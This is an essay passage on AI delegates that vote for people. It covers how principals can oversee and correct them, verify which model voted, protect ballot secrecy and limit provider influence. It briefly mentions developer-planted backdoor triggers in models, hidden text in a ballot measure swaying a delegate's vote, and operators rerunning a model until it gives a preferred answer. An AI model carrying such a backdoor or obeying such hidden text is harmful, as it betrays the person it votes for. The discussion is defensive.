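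Users told the agent what was wrong and asked for a rewrite in only 12 cases, and they saved the result in 9 of them. Some wanted a weaker claim, such as calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others wanted a second consideration added to the one the agent had argued for. One complained of not understanding the opinion. Another objected to an argument for world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up. About half of the 12 cases followed a special email about opinions that looked risky, so they show what people correct when prompted, but not how often they would correct the agent unprompted.

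A correction usually updated the agent's memory and so affected its later opinions, but it didn't change opinions the agent had already given in other deliberations. The memory is a single text, with no links from a sentence to the opinions that relied on it. A user who finds a mistake therefore has to search for its effects one at a time, and the search takes longer the more the agent has done for that user.

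Habermolt's deliberations stay open until someone closes them, so a person can still correct a delegate's mistake before then. In a vote on a measure such as a library tax, finding the mistake after the votes are in helps only with the next measure.

### Oversight that takes little time

The best time to catch a mistake is therefore before the vote. Fulay and colleagues want investors to receive each decision with the reasons for it. If the delegate sends these a few days ahead, the nurse can still act on them:

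> On Thursday at noon I will vote **yes** on the county library tax.
> **For:** entry 14. You support taxes for services that anyone can use. *(Your words, 9 November)*
> **Against:** entry 21. You oppose new taxes above $100 a year per household. This one is $38.
> **Tested confidence:** 88%
> Change my vote · You got me wrong · I changed my mind

The numbered entries let the nurse test the delegate's reasons. She or a program acting for her can remove entry 14 and have the delegate vote again. If it still votes yes and no other entry supports the tax, the reason it gave wasn't the real one.

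*Habermolt* proposes the last two buttons because the platform could not distinguish a misrepresentation from a change of mind. If the delegate got her wrong, for example by applying a remark about clinics to libraries, it should correct the entry, list the other votes that relied on it, and count the vote as a mistake when it next checks its calibration. If she changed her mind, it should add a new dated entry and keep the old one to explain her past votes. It should not count the change as a mistake, because that would understate how accurately it reads her.

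She won't always know which button to press, since people readily adopt views they never expressed. Quoting her interview next to the entry would help. The delegate's explanation may also have changed her mind, and Fulay and colleagues call for research on how to present explanations without undue persuasion.

Advance notices go unread, so the delegate also needs audits. Habermolt picks the riskiest action for its weekly email, which is sensible, but its model estimates risk by comparing the action with the agent's memory. If the memory is wrong, an opinion that follows it will look safe. Random checks can catch these errors. If one in ten of the delegate's votes is wrong, 24 random checks over a year have a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.9²⁴). The nurse should say how she would vote before she sees what the delegate did. Her answers also serve as new test votes, including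 on measures where the delegate was confident enough not to ask.

A delegate's authority needs an end date, because without one it could go on voting for years after its principal lost interest or died. Low and Duys acknowledge the worry that learning what someone would prefer is very different from having a mandate to act for them. Yearly renewal at least makes the principal grant that mandate again.

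The body that counts the votes has to enforce a withdrawal. If the nurse only tells her delegate to stop, a second copy that still holds her voting credentials can keep voting, so she should be able to cancel the credentials. If the delegate bargains, the assembly also needs a rule on whether her withdrawal cancels the deals it has already made.

The nurse could add these rules:

> 12. On votes under rule 1, act without asking only if your tested confidence is above 85%, or above 70% for schools and other local matters.
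> 13. Three days before each vote, tell me how you will vote and which entries you used.
> 14. Twice a month, pick one of your past votes at random. Ask me how I would have voted before you show me yours.
> 15. Your authority ends on 30 November 2027 unless I renew it, or sooner if I withdraw it.

### Proving which delegate voted

All of this assumes that the delegate the nurse approved is the one that votes. Its provider might switch to a cheaper model overnight, or somebody might edit her record. Three techniques can provide evidence of whether either has happened.

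**Signed versions and logs.** A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the code. The nurse can sign the hashes of her record, her mandate, the instructions and the model with a key that only she has. For each vote, the log stores the measure's text, those hashes, the result and the hash of the previous log entry. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect a deleted or altered entry. But a dishonest server operator can run a different version and log the approved one, and the log will still be intact. If the provider keeps its model's weights private, the nurse can't calculate the model's hash and has to trust the one the provider gives her.

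**Secure hardware.** A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer built to keep outsiders from seeing or changing what runs inside it. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running. This addresses the problem of the dishonest server if the nurse's own device checks the signature. Buterin recommends such hardware for private use of remote models but warns that it "gets broken all the time", so an attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. He extended a cryptocurrency slogan about holding one's own keys to "Not your silicon, not your keys" in a talk reported in FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026).

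A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A delegate could use one to prove that an agreed formula gives a yes when applied to a record the nurse signed, without showing the record. The proof relies on mathematics, so nobody has to trust the computer that ran the formula. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation it checks, so the method suits a statistical delegate with a handful of weights better than a large language model.

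| Technique | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed versions and logs | What the nurse approved, and that nobody has altered the log since | Whether the approved version really ran |
| Secure hardware | Which program ran, if the chip is sound | Whether someone has broken the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the agreed calculation on the signed record gives this vote | Whether the calculation was a good one |

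None of these proves that the run was the only one. Because a model's answers vary, someone who controls the computer could repeat the run until the answer suits them. If a delegate votes "yes" 60% of the time on a close measure, five runs have a 92% chance of producing at least one "no" (1 − 0.6⁵), and that "no" would come with a valid proof. One remedy is to make the model's random choices depend on a number that nobody can know until voting opens.

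None of them proves that the record describes the nurse's views accurately, either. If the delegate wrote down the opposite of her view on rent control and she signed it without noticing, the hardware would still attest to a vote she opposes. A vote changed by hidden text in the measure would also pass, because the approved delegate did read that text and produce that vote. The log would preserve the text, which would help someone work out later what had happened.

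### Receipts and the secret ballot

Evidence that lets the nurse check her vote also lets her prove it to someone else. A secret ballot protects her partly because she can't prove how she voted. Her employer may demand that she oppose a staffing measure, or a campaign may offer her $50 for her vote, and either could use a signed log to check whether she complied.

Delegates could also make vote-buying cheaper. A buyer now has to check every vote. With delegates, the buyer could pay people to install a preference record that the buyer chose, and would then need to check its hash only once to get a year of votes. An employer could use threats to make workers install such a record.

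Buterin's proposal of February 2026 aims to prevent both coercion and bribery. *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026) reports that it would combine personal voting models with zero-knowledge proofs to hide who voters are. Sensitive data would go through secure hardware or *multi-party computation*, in which several computers share a calculation but no single computer has all the data.

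Zero-knowledge proofs can't do this alone, as Buterin has said, according to bitbank's *Vitalik氏、ゼロ知識証明だけでは投票などのユースケースを実現できないと述べる*. A proof can hide the nurse's vote from everyone else, but she knows the secrets that went into it and can show them to a vote buyer. The additions Buterin lists include a trusted third party, multi-party computation, secure hardware, and encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it.

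*State of Private Voting 2026* (Guilding, Valov and Serrano, 2025) surveys the private voting systems on Ethereum. In one well-known design, MACI, a voter can secretly replace the key that controls her vote. If she then shows a buyer a vote signed with the old key, the buyer can't tell whether it counted. But a coordinator who processes the votes can see them, so voters have to trust the coordinator not to reveal them.

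Delegates complicate this defence. If the delegate's log records the replacement, a buyer can demand to see the log. If the delegate always votes the same way on the same measure, a buyer who obtains its record and settings can run a copy to learn how it voted. The nurse would need a way to override her delegate without leaving a trace in its log, but then the log would no longer show how she really voted.

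How much this matters depends on the ballot. In a public election, the delegate can recommend votes and leave the nurse to mark the ballot herself. Its log then records only its advice, which she can check before she votes. A fund has to know what its investors' delegates decided to add up their votes, but it can keep individual votes from other people. Many DAOs publish every vote with the address that cast it, which makes both auditing and bribery easy. A DAO that moved to private voting would have to replace public inspection with checks by an auditor.

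A person can also audit her delegate on practice measures, and attestation can show that the same version handles the real measures. Her practice results are weaker evidence of any particular real vote. Auditing this way doesn't protect her from someone who can make her hand over the record.

Courts may also be able to obtain it. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that every exchange with an AI system leaves a lasting log, which litigators and governments could use. The law firm expects US law to give such logs little protection, because the right against self-incrimination generally doesn't cover the contents of documents people created voluntarily. A record of why someone opposes limits on hospital strikes reveals much more than the vote does. The nurse should keep the full record on her own device, give others only its hash, and delete reasons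 she no longer needs for corrections.

### Who controls the delegate

The record is hardest to keep from the model's provider, because the model has to read it. Buterin's other proposals this year largely address this problem. He runs what he can on his own laptop. For tasks that need a stronger remote model, *ZK API Usage Credits*, which he wrote with a co-author, describes a way to pay in advance and then send queries that the provider can't link to the payer or to one another. A user might deposit $100 in a digital currency and make 500 such queries. *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Unveils “Paranoid Mode” Privacy Stack For AI Agents* (Faridi, 2026) reports that by October Buterin had combined anonymous payment with network anonymity and prompt handling on the user's own device.

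Anonymous payment protects the privacy of someone using a delegate less than that of someone asking unrelated questions. If every query includes the same record of a nurse who opposes a school merger and allows no exceptions to her views on patients' rights, the provider can link the queries by their content and perhaps work out who she is. To make this harder, a program on her device would have to remove identifying details and send only the entries relevant to each measure, but it could also leave out an entry that mattered.

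Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* covers a more ambitious idea, obfuscation, which would turn a program into a form that anyone can run but nobody can inspect. An obfuscated delegate could vote from any computer without exposing how it decides. Buterin concedes that a secure and usable version is still out of reach.

Privacy wouldn't settle whose interests the delegate serves. A company that supplies delegates may have a stake in a tax on data centres or a rule about AI liability, and a fund that supplies them may want to stay on good terms with the companies whose ballots it votes on. Either could influence votes without altering them, because whoever writes the interview chooses the questions. Low and Duys give the hypothetical example of a parent deciding whether to ban social media for under-15s, who leans towards a ban when asked about children's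 mental health but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. They add that if people never come back to correct their agents, the agents end up reflecting the firm that built the underlying model.

Running a model at home removes the provider's access to the record but not all of the provider's influence. One of Buterin's concerns is hidden backdoors, where a developer trains a model to serve the developer when a certain trigger appears. Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal how the developer trained it. Local models are also weaker. The one on Buterin's laptop gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km; the correct figure is 2,768 km. That was in April, and local models have improved since, but the nurse may still have to choose between a more private delegate and a more accurate one.

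A principal couldn't detect a small bias in her delegate on her own. Suppose the delegate is right on 78% of ordinary measures and 75% of those that affect its provider. She would need about 3,100 votes of each kind for an 80% chance of confirming the difference, and she might cast thirty in her life. An independent auditor could pool votes from thousands of principals, with their permission, and compare measures that affect the provider with similar ones that don't. For example, it could compare a tax on data centres with a tax on warehouses. A three-point difference would be worth detecting because the same bias in a million delegates could decide a close vote.

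The law doesn't yet make clear who is responsible if a delegate votes against its principal's wishes. Fulay and colleagues point out that rules on financial duties assume human decision-makers, and that people find it hard to contest a decision they can't inspect. Until the law is clearer, the nurse's protection will depend mostly on her contract and her ability to leave. The contract should require the provider to disclose its interests in any measure, hand those votes back to her, and give notice before it changes the model. She should also keep her own copies of her record, her mandate and a set of votes that no provider has seen, so that she can test a rival's delegate before switching.
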